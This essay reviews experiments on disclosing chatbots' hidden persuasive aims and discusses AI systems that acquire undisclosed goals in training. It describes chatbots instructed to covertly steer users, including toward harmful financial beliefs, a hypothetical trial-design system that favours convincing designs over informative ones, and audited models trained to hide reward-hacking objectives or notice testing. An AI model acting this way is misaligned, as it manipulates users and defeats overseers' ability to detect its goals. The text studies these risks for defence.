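A traveller who knows that a booking chatbot earns commission from certain airlines can check other flights before paying. But people often fail to use what they know about a human adviser's stake, and some find the advice harder to refuse once the adviser has revealed it. In 2026, three groups of researchers each gave a chatbot a hidden aim, told some participants something about it, and measured how much the chatbot still influenced them. One kind of disclosure made no difference, while another removed more than three-quarters of the chatbot's influence.

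### "Sponsored" labels on books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software randomly made a fifth of the displayed books sponsored, so without steering, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

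After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book | Kept it after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
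| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to be subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The chat format made little difference. The large increase came when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade. A warning that the chatbot would promote some books, together with a "Sponsored" label beside each of them, reduced the share of people who chose one by only 5.7 percentage points. That reduction could be due to chance, as the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. The comparison is also slightly weaker than a normal randomised one, because the group with labels took part two to three weeks after the group without them.

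Most people who had the warning and the labels still said they noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues also asked which books the chatbot had favoured, and scored anyone who had noticed nothing as zero. Average accuracy was 18% without the labels, 35% with them and under 10% when the chatbot was instructed to be subtle. People who did notice a bias were usually right about its direction. In the group with labels, 87% of the books they named were sponsored.

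The chatbots' tactics help explain why the labels did so little. The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books, and they attached caveats to the others or described them in a flat sentence or two. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions. The labels marked only the sponsored books, but much of the steering was in what the chatbots wrote about the others. A patient who knows that her surgeon profits from an operation could similarly miss how little the surgeon said about exercise. Even with the labels, the chatbots used much the same tactics, and they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

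People seem to have learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. In the group with labels, 23 of the 155 people who had kept their book now took the dollar. A similar proportion did so in the group without labels (26 of 152). Some of them may have been reacting to the news that they had been in an experiment on manipulation, but they had already known that the chatbot was promoting certain books.

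Salvi and colleagues interpret the similar rates of keeping the book as a sign that the chatbots had created real interest in the sponsored titles. It may also be that most people did not care much which book they got, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book that typically sold for around $7. Ignoring the labels did them little harm, because the sponsored books were picked at random and were on average as suitable as the others. The experiment shows that chatbots can strongly influence a choice like this, but people may be harder to persuade when a bad choice would hurt them.

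*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers. About half of the participants did not notice any advertisements, even with a disclosure on the screen. Few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the advertising instead, so they were relying on the adviser they had begun to doubt.

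### What Article 50 makes providers reveal

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough, though health and financial advice will probably call for reminders. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough. According to the law firm CMS, a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

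Article 50 does not require a company to reveal that its chatbot earns commission or has instructions to promote something. The European Commission leaves such matters to other laws, including a consumer directive that forbids misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. The guidelines come closest to requiring disclosure of a stake when they deal with AI agents, which can make bookings or negotiate contracts. An agent must reveal that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. A patient contacted by a hospital's agent would therefore know that the hospital had sent it, but not whether it had instructions to fill the operating theatres.

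*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice on 1,500 UK adults in the week before Article 50 took effect. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated their support again. Everyone knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign for the policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal.

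One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both stating that the chatbot was an AI. A third group saw a card that also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and stated that the chatbot was supposed to hide its goal. Their banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group with no notice and by 13.1 points in the group that saw only the AI notice. The experiment was large enough to rule out the notice having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost everyone who saw the notice remembered it afterwards, but they learned nothing new from it, because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The notice required by Article 50 may be more useful on the telephone, where a synthetic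 voice can pass for a person.

Support rose by only 6.3 points in the group that saw the chatbot's aim and instructions. These participants looked harder for flaws in the arguments and found the conversation more manipulative. They also judged the campaign more harshly, though they were not noticeably angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so leaving early does not explain the chatbot's reduced influence.

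Halving a chatbot's influence does not necessarily protect people, because those who discount sound evidence on account of its source end up less well informed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies they tested. This suggests, but only weakly, that people discounted whatever the chatbot argued instead of picking out its weaker arguments. The evidence is weak because the statistical method pulls the estimates for individual policies toward the average.

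### Pointing out the tactics as they happen

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed kind of disclosure with 488 Americans. Participants chose one of a few advice topics on which they had no strong opinion. The chatbot had instructions to steer them toward a harmful conclusion without revealing that it had an agenda. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions.

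About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag beneath each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. People who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might work on them, and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

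Participants without DISARM moved 15.3 points toward the harmful belief on a scale from 0 to 100, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The DISARM group also had less trust in the chatbot's intentions, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0 in the other group. Their stated intention to follow the advice was lower too, but by a smaller margin.

People who used DISARM confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. They disputed the content of its advice in 28% and showed no resistance in about 40%. People who resisted in more of their messages changed their beliefs less, but they may have been harder to persuade from the start.

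Two features of the experiment make it uncertain how well DISARM would work elsewhere. The chatbot had instructions to back off when people resisted, so some of the protection may have come from those instructions. A chatbot that pushed harder after each objection might have kept more of its influence. Participants also had to send at least seven messages, so it is unknown how many would otherwise have closed the window, which might have protected them better than arguing.

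### Why the results differ

The table compares the disclosures. For the books, influence is the percentage of people who chose a sponsored title, minus the 20% expected by chance.

| What people learned | When | Influence without disclosure | Influence with disclosure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser is an AI | Before and during | 12.6 | 13.1 | None |
| Which books are sponsored | Before and during | 41.2 | 35.5 | 14%, not significant |
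| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Before and during | 12.6 | 6.3 | 50% |
| Its tactics and hidden incentives | After the third reply | 15.3 | 3.3 | 78% |

The reductions are only roughly comparable, because choosing a book is a different outcome from giving a rating on a scale, but the pattern is too strong to dismiss. Even a fall of 15 percentage points, about the largest consistent with the book data, would have removed little more than a third of the chatbot's influence. Learning about the chatbot's behaviour seems to matter more than learning about its identity or the product. The best evidence for this comes from the UK experiment, in which everyone had the same chatbot and task, and only the information on the screen differed.

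Timing probably does not explain the pattern, because the most effective disclosure came last, after the chatbot had had three chances to influence people. However, no experiment gave people the same information at different times, so DISARM might have worked even better if it had come earlier. It might also have worked less well, because people who have seen a tactic used on them may take the explanation more seriously.

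The stakes may explain part of the difference between the books and DISARM. People had little to lose by accepting a sponsored novel, but they had good reason to resist advice that could harm their finances. Harmful advice may also be easier to reject once someone has pointed out what is wrong with it. But the stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because disclosure also halved the chatbot's influence on the UK participants. They had less at stake personally, since one person's view of a policy rarely changes what happens to them.

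In the two experiments on beliefs, people had also rated the statement before the conversation, so they could resist the chatbot by keeping their original rating. The book buyers had no earlier choice to keep. They had to pick a book, and most of what they knew about the options came from the chatbot's descriptions.

A patient seeking medical advice is often in the book buyers' position. Suppose the woman with the bad back consults a chatbot run by a chain of surgery centres and sees that it has instructions to promote surgery. She can reasonably give its recommendation less weight, but she still needs to know what else might help her back. A neutral table would help her less than it helps someone choosing a flight.

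### Does a chatbot create social pressure?

People can feel pressure to comply when a human adviser reveals a stake. That pressure should be weaker with a chatbot, which has no prize to lose and cannot take offence as a surgeon might. The results are consistent with this, since none of the disclosures clearly increased a chatbot's influence.

This evidence is only indirect, because none of the three experiments was designed to measure whether people felt pressed to help the chatbot. Smith and colleagues mention the burden of disclosure as a risk but don't test for it. Most of the disclosures also came from the website rather than the chatbot, which may have reduced any pressure, as disclosure by a third party does with human advisers. The chatbot with labelled books came closest to disclosing its own stake, because it was instructed to mention sponsorship whenever it discussed a sponsored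 book outside the list. This did not lead people to choose sponsored books more often.

A chatbot could still try to pressure people into agreeing. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI systems used guilt and appeals for sympathy to influence people. A user might also feel awkward about refusing if a doctor or a shop assistant would see the conversation. People who used DISARM seldom challenged the chatbot's motives, but it is unclear whether they were being polite or saw no point in arguing about motives with a machine. In a direct test, a chatbot and a person would each disclose the same stake in the same words and ask for an immediate answer. Researchers would then compare how many people agreed and how uncomfortable they felt about refusing.

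### Disclosures that were true and complete

In all three experiments, the researchers gave the chatbot its hidden aim, so they could disclose it truthfully and completely. Salvi and colleagues' software chose the sponsored books, so it could label every one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr copied the chatbot's instructions onto a card. In the DISARM experiment, the chatbot selected a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed both.

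A company could publish its chatbot's instructions in the same way, but users would then have to trust the company to describe its own stake honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that such a disclosure could be misleading, and argue that disclosure should be mandatory and open to audit. They suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a model because these require advertisements to name their sponsors, although the rules do not cover chatbots.

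Someone who can see only the conversation has a much harder task. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify manipulation from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model given the same task scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against their labels, so they used the chatbot's own plan instead. Better models may do better, but it is hard to check whether a detector is right when careful readers disagree about which replies are manipulative.

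A detector that works from text would also flag some honest replies. None of the experiments put the same warnings on an honest chatbot, so they do not show how people would respond to a mistaken one. The people who resisted may have recognised bad advice, or may have become suspicious of everything the chatbot wrote. If they were only suspicious, a mistaken warning could lead the woman with the bad back to reject sound advice to try exercise before surgery.

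## What is human approval worth when an AI's own goals may differ from ours?

Unlike the chatbots in the disclosure experiments, an AI system can pick up an aim in training that nobody wrote down. Developers grade a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more like those that scored well. They hope it learns to give good answers, but it may learn to give answers that graders like. Smith and colleagues note that training on people's preferences can inadvertently reward agreeable replies that reinforce what users already believe. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden goals, cites joint work with OpenAI on the same problem. As training by reward went on, models could increasingly favour what graders preferred over what users had asked for.

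A divergent goal is an aim that an AI system pursues but the person it advises does not share, whatever its source. When a sponsor's commission produces such a goal, someone at the company knows about it, but possibly nobody knows about a goal that emerged from training.

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system to design a clinical trial of a new drug for chronic back pain, including the dose, who may take part, how long to follow them and what counts as success. An official has to approve the design before any patient takes the drug. She can check that the budget adds up, but the details rest on simulations that nobody at the ministry can follow. Suppose also that the system scored well in training when reviewers found its designs convincing, and that it now favours convincing designs over informative ones. It proposes measuring pain after six weeks, when the drug still works well, although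 patients need to know whether it works after a year. The official approves the design because six weeks is a defensible choice and makes the trial cheap.

### How much her approval adds

Suppose that 90 of every 100 designs from this system are sound, 10 have a serious flaw, and the official approves every sound one. If she spots eight of the ten flawed designs, she approves 92, and about 98% of those are sound. If she spots only one, she approves 99, and about 91% are sound, so her approval adds almost nothing to the 90% she could have assumed without reading any of them.

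Training a system to win approval can make this worse. The system might learn to avoid the flaws she would notice, which would be a real improvement. Or it might learn to present the same flaws in a form she misses, and then all ten get through. She would approve nearly everything in both cases, so she cannot tell from a high approval rate which has happened.

### What patients have that the official may lack

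Most patients cannot check their surgeon's advice either, yet relying on their consent still seems tolerable, largely because consent is not their only protection. The table lists five other protections and how well each carries over to an AI system with a goal that nobody chose.

| What helps the patient | With an AI system |
|---|---|
| The kind of stake is known | Mostly fails |
| The adviser can state the stake | Weakens, and may fail |
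| Other advisers have different stakes | Weakens |
| Results can be compared across many patients | Holds for small, frequent decisions and fails for large, rare ones |
| The adviser can be sued or struck off | Holds for the developer, fails for the system |

The woman with the bad back knows that her surgeon earns more by operating, so she knows which advice to question. The official has no similar guide, because an AI's divergent goal might affect the dose, the length of the trial or the choice of patients, and might skew them in either direction. The official's best guess is that training pushed the system toward whatever graders rewarded. This is a much vaguer warning than a surgeon's fee, but it is a reason to look hardest at the parts of the design that impress her most.

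A surgeon can also tell a patient about owning a share in a surgery centre, even if the surgeon sincerely believes that the share has no influence. Anyone can look up the share. A goal picked up in training exists only in the model's learned parameters, and nobody knows how reliably models can report such goals. If the official asks the system whether it has any aims of its own and it says no, she has learned little, because a system with a divergent goal might well say the same.

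Second opinions are also a weaker safeguard with AI, but for a different reason. A patient can guess that her insurer's interests oppose her surgeon's. The official could ask another company's model to review the design, but she would not know whether its goals oppose the first model's. Developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, so the models may share a bias. For example, all seven models that Chen and colleagues examined recommended medical tests far more freely than drugs.

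AI systems might be easier than doctors to check by comparing many cases. A surgeon may do 400 operations a year, while a model can give millions of answers, and someone could compare those answers with what happened afterwards. That would work for advice about colds, but a drug trial takes years, and a national plan for the power grid is made only once. Economists also needed two groups of doctors who were paid differently to see the effect of fees. If one AI system designed most of the country's trials, there would be no other group to compare them with.

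The ministry could sue the developer or stop using the system, much as a medical board can strike off a surgeon. But the threat of losing a licence also affects what surgeons recommend beforehand, and there is little reason to expect a lawsuit against the developer to affect the system's advice unless the developer retrains it. Liability may still influence how developers train their models, as Chen and colleagues suspected in the case of chatbots' medical advice. But it gives developers a reason to avoid only harms that someone could trace to them, and harm from a trial that ended months too early would be hard to trace.

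### Applying the rule from Moore's case

The duty to disclose in Moore's case covers only interests the doctor already has when asking for consent. That limit would not matter for the trial design, because a goal the AI acquired in training is in place before anyone asks the first question.

It is hard to find someone to bear a duty to disclose an AI system's goal. The duty depends on an adviser who knows about the interest and has something to fear from hiding it. The system may be unable to report its goal, and it has no money to pay damages. The developer has money but may not know about the goal either, and the duty would probably not bind it, just as it did not bind the companies in Moore's case.

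The Supreme Court of California added that no law stops doctors from doing research in the field in which they treat patients, and that medical progress often depends on those who do both. It was willing to leave the conflict of interest in place for the sake of that progress. A ministry could likewise argue that a system which designs better trials than its own staff is worth using despite some unknown bias. That argument is harder to assess because the bias is unknown, whereas Moore could have been told what Golde stood to gain.

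Justice Mosk's objections apply with more force. He thought patients would seldom be able to prove that a prudent person who knew about the doctor's interest would have refused. Most prudent officials would probably still have approved a cheap six-week trial even if they had been warned that the system tends to favour designs that reviewers like. Mosk also thought that a right to refuse was a limited power. The system may have compared hundreds of designs before proposing one, and the official can veto only that one. She could ask for the rest, but she cannot judge them. If refusing means no trial at all, she also has to weigh her doubts against the needs of patients who are in pain now.

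Some developers have begun to disclose what they find in their own models. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The adviser does not need to know its own interest for this to work, because the developer examines it and reports the findings. But disclosure is voluntary and can cover only behaviour that OpenAI has noticed.

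### What people can do to an AI that they cannot do to a surgeon

AI systems are in some ways much easier to investigate than doctors. The ministry can read a system's instructions if the company provides them, whereas no patient can read what a hospital manager told her surgeon. Reading the instructions helps reveal a sponsor's influence, but not a goal the system acquired in training, because that goal would not appear in them.

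Testers can also put the same question to a system thousands of times and change one detail each time. Wu and colleagues used this method to measure how sponsorship changed flight recommendations. For the trial design, testers might vary whether the prompt says that the reviewers are statisticians or politicians. If the system proposes longer trials for the statisticians, its advice depends on who will judge it. But testers need some idea of which stake to vary, and Wu and colleagues knew because they had invented the sponsors.

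Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model shortly before release miss a good deal. Some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, in which case thousands of trials could all give the same misleading result.

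A third possibility is to stop advisers from profiting from their advice. South Korea did this when it barred doctors from selling the drugs they prescribed, and prescribing changed soon afterwards. A finished AI system already receives no reward when the official approves its design, but it may still favor convincing designs because of rewards it received in training, much as a surgeon who moved to a salary might keep the habits of fee-for-service. To change that tendency, developers would have to retrain the system on something better than reviewers' approval. For a drug trial, that might be whether the results held up years later, which is slow and expensive to find out.

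### Searching for a hidden objective

The remaining option is to study the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a goal they knew nothing about. The researchers first taught a model about supposed flaws in the programs that grade answers in training, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model went on to exploit others it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from the grading programs. This is close to the goal in the trial example, except that the researchers instilled it deliberately.

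Four teams who did not know about the aim then investigated the model, and three of them found the aim. Their methods included searching the training data, probing the model's behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The fourth team, like the official, could only question the model, without access to its internals or training data, and did not find the aim.

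One model is a small sample, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 56. Each is a version of an open-weight model trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Some learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. At first, many of the models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, which is mildly encouraging evidence that models can report such things. The researchers then trained them not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

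A second AI system investigated each model and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows the results with ordinary conversation alone and with some of the extra tools.

| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and records of standard automated tests | 30.9% |
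| Conversation and a tool that shifts the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a helper that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tool, which did not look inside the model, succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned from documents. It helped much less with models that had learned from sample conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also had the stronger training against confessing. A goal that develops in ordinary training is probably more like one learned from sample conversations, since the model would learn it by practising behaviour that earns reward.

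Tools for studying models' internals helped less than the results of the three teams in 2025 might suggest. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and on models trained with sample conversations they made almost no difference. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool could turn up good evidence, the investigator sometimes ignored the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise or failed to draw a conclusion. Their investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

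A successful audit would also give the official less than the percentages imply. In the benchmark, someone knew the right answer and could pick it out of ten guesses, whereas in a real audit she would have ten suspicions and no known answer to check them against. All 56 models had something to find, so the success rates also do not measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. Behaviours that showed up in everyday replies, such as flattery, were easy to find. Always deferring to the user was much harder to detect, with 17 successes in 64 audits by conversation alone, although the standard automated tests raised that to 41.

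These results support using audits before relying on a system, but a clean audit does not prove that the system has no divergent goal. If the official initially thinks there is a 20% chance of such a goal, and an auditor would detect it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit should lower her estimate to about 10%. That reduction is useful, but she would still want other protection before a trial that could not be repeated.

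### Separating the system that proposes from the system that assesses

A physiatrist who sees patients before the surgeon does can reduce operations without knowing anything about the surgeon's motives. The ministry could add a similar check by having one system design the trial and a different one criticise it. Human advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments exaggerated more when they knew that the person they were advising would get a second opinion. The ministry could avoid this more easily than a patient can, by leaving the second system out of the first one's instructions.

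Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a more demanding version in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards whichever wins. The judge does not need to know the answer, because each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Like a patient whose insurer and surgeon disagree, the official would have two advisers with opposed interests, and she would know their interests were opposed because someone set them up that way.

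Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges chose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debating models could read. The judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% of the time without any help. This is good evidence that people can judge some advice they could not check alone. But each question had a known answer, and the debaters could quote the story to support it. Debaters would have no such text to quote on whether a six-week trial will mislead doctors about a drug, and two systems that share a blind spot would not raise the problem.

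### Outside evaluators in the laboratories

The team without access to the model's internals did worst in the 2025 audit, so it matters who gets that access. Until recently, outside evaluators had to rely heavily on the companies' goodwill. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

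In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so evaluators would see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic asks that evaluators own no equity in the company they evaluate, a condition that surgeons who own surgery centres would not meet. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

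METR's first report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because it could help other developers. METR had the right to reveal that this had happened and to list what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment much as a patient trusts a doctor's. That is still better than having to trust the company, because METR does not sell the model.

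OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its assessment in unusual detail. Transluce's staff would have six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how answers are graded). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

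NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who consider this much less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that few can talk to its employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

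The terms do protect evaluators in one important respect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But it cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

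Evaluators can have stakes too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. He thinks Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, looks like contract work. A subtler problem for all four evaluators is that the company they assess decides whether they come back. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, advisers exaggerated less when someone might return to them, but that someone was the person they advised. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published the areas it wanted assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication. There are good reasons to fix a security flaw before describing it, but a second opinion isn't worth much if the first surgeon can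 choose who gives it and set the questions.

The official would benefit from this work indirectly. An evaluator with access to training records might discover that a system had learned to favour whatever reviewers find convincing, and publish a warning. The official would then know which way to adjust, like a patient who knows about a doctor's fee. But evaluators are unlikely to look at her trial. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concentrates on models that covertly subvert their developers, a much more dramatic failure than a slightly flattering choice of follow-up period. It also warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

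### A duty of loyalty

Some lawyers and computer scientists would rather impose a fiduciary duty than rely on disclosure. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) set out a procedure for designing and auditing AI systems that organisations use to carry out a fiduciary duty they already owe. Designers should identify the setting in which the system will operate and the people it serves, then assess those people's best interests. They must then make the system loyal to those interests and suitably careful. Benthall and Shekman present this as a way to make up for people's incomplete consent when they deal with complex technology.

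In the trial example, the second step raises the question of whom the system should serve. The ministry is the customer, but the people with the most to lose are the patients who will take the drug, including those who take it years later because the trial seemed to succeed. A system loyal to the patients would propose the longer trial even if the official preferred a quick one.

A fiduciary duty would also address some of Mosk's complaints, because it could bind the organisation behind the adviser and might not require proof that a prudent official would have refused. The families in *D.A.B. v. Brown* wanted this standard. But one of its remedies, making the adviser give up the profit, works less well for a goal that nobody chose, because the developer may have earned nothing from the short follow-up period.

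Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more doubtful about borrowing from the law of human agents. Kolt argues that the incentives, monitoring and penalties traditionally used to control human agents may not work on systems that act very fast, on a vast scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. Benthall and Shekman's procedure avoids part of this problem by putting the duty on people, but designers can follow its instruction to make the system loyal only if they know how. Making developers legally responsible for a system's divergent goals does not give them a way to find or remove those goals.

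### Can approval be made meaningful, or must alignment come first?

Supporters of debate and similar methods think that people can oversee systems that know more than they do, because judging an argument is often easier than producing it. A patient who could not diagnose herself can still follow a disagreement between two doctors. A ministry with several competing systems, a team of auditors and the power to refuse would be better placed than any patient. On this view, the AI systems do not need perfectly aligned goals, just as surgeons do not need to be indifferent to money.

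Others think that alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, has to come before reliance on human approval. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot check the plans of a system that understands a field much better than they do, because they cannot foresee all the consequences of what it proposes. If so, relying on the official's approval would be safe only if the system's goals were already good, and then the approval would add little.

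The second view seems right when an official must accept or reject a whole plan that she cannot judge. In the arithmetic above, an official who could spot only one flaw in ten raised the share of sound designs by less than a percentage point, and nearly all her confidence came from the quality of the system. But alignment cannot simply come first, because someone has to decide whether a developer has achieved it. That person also has to approve something they cannot fully check, relying on audits and outside evaluations like those of 2025 and 2026.

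The value of an approval also depends on what happens after it. The ministry could approve the drug for 20 volunteers and review the results before approving it for 200. A separate committee could watch for harm and stop the trial early. The second approval would then rest partly on results that the system did not write, and a mistake in the dose would be found while few people were taking the drug. The ministry could also follow the first patients for a year, whatever the design specified. Approval in stages protects people much less when a plan has to be carried out all at once, as with a dam or a change to the whole power grid, or when the damage takes decades to appear. For those plans, the official has to rely mostly on the system's goals, which she knows least about.
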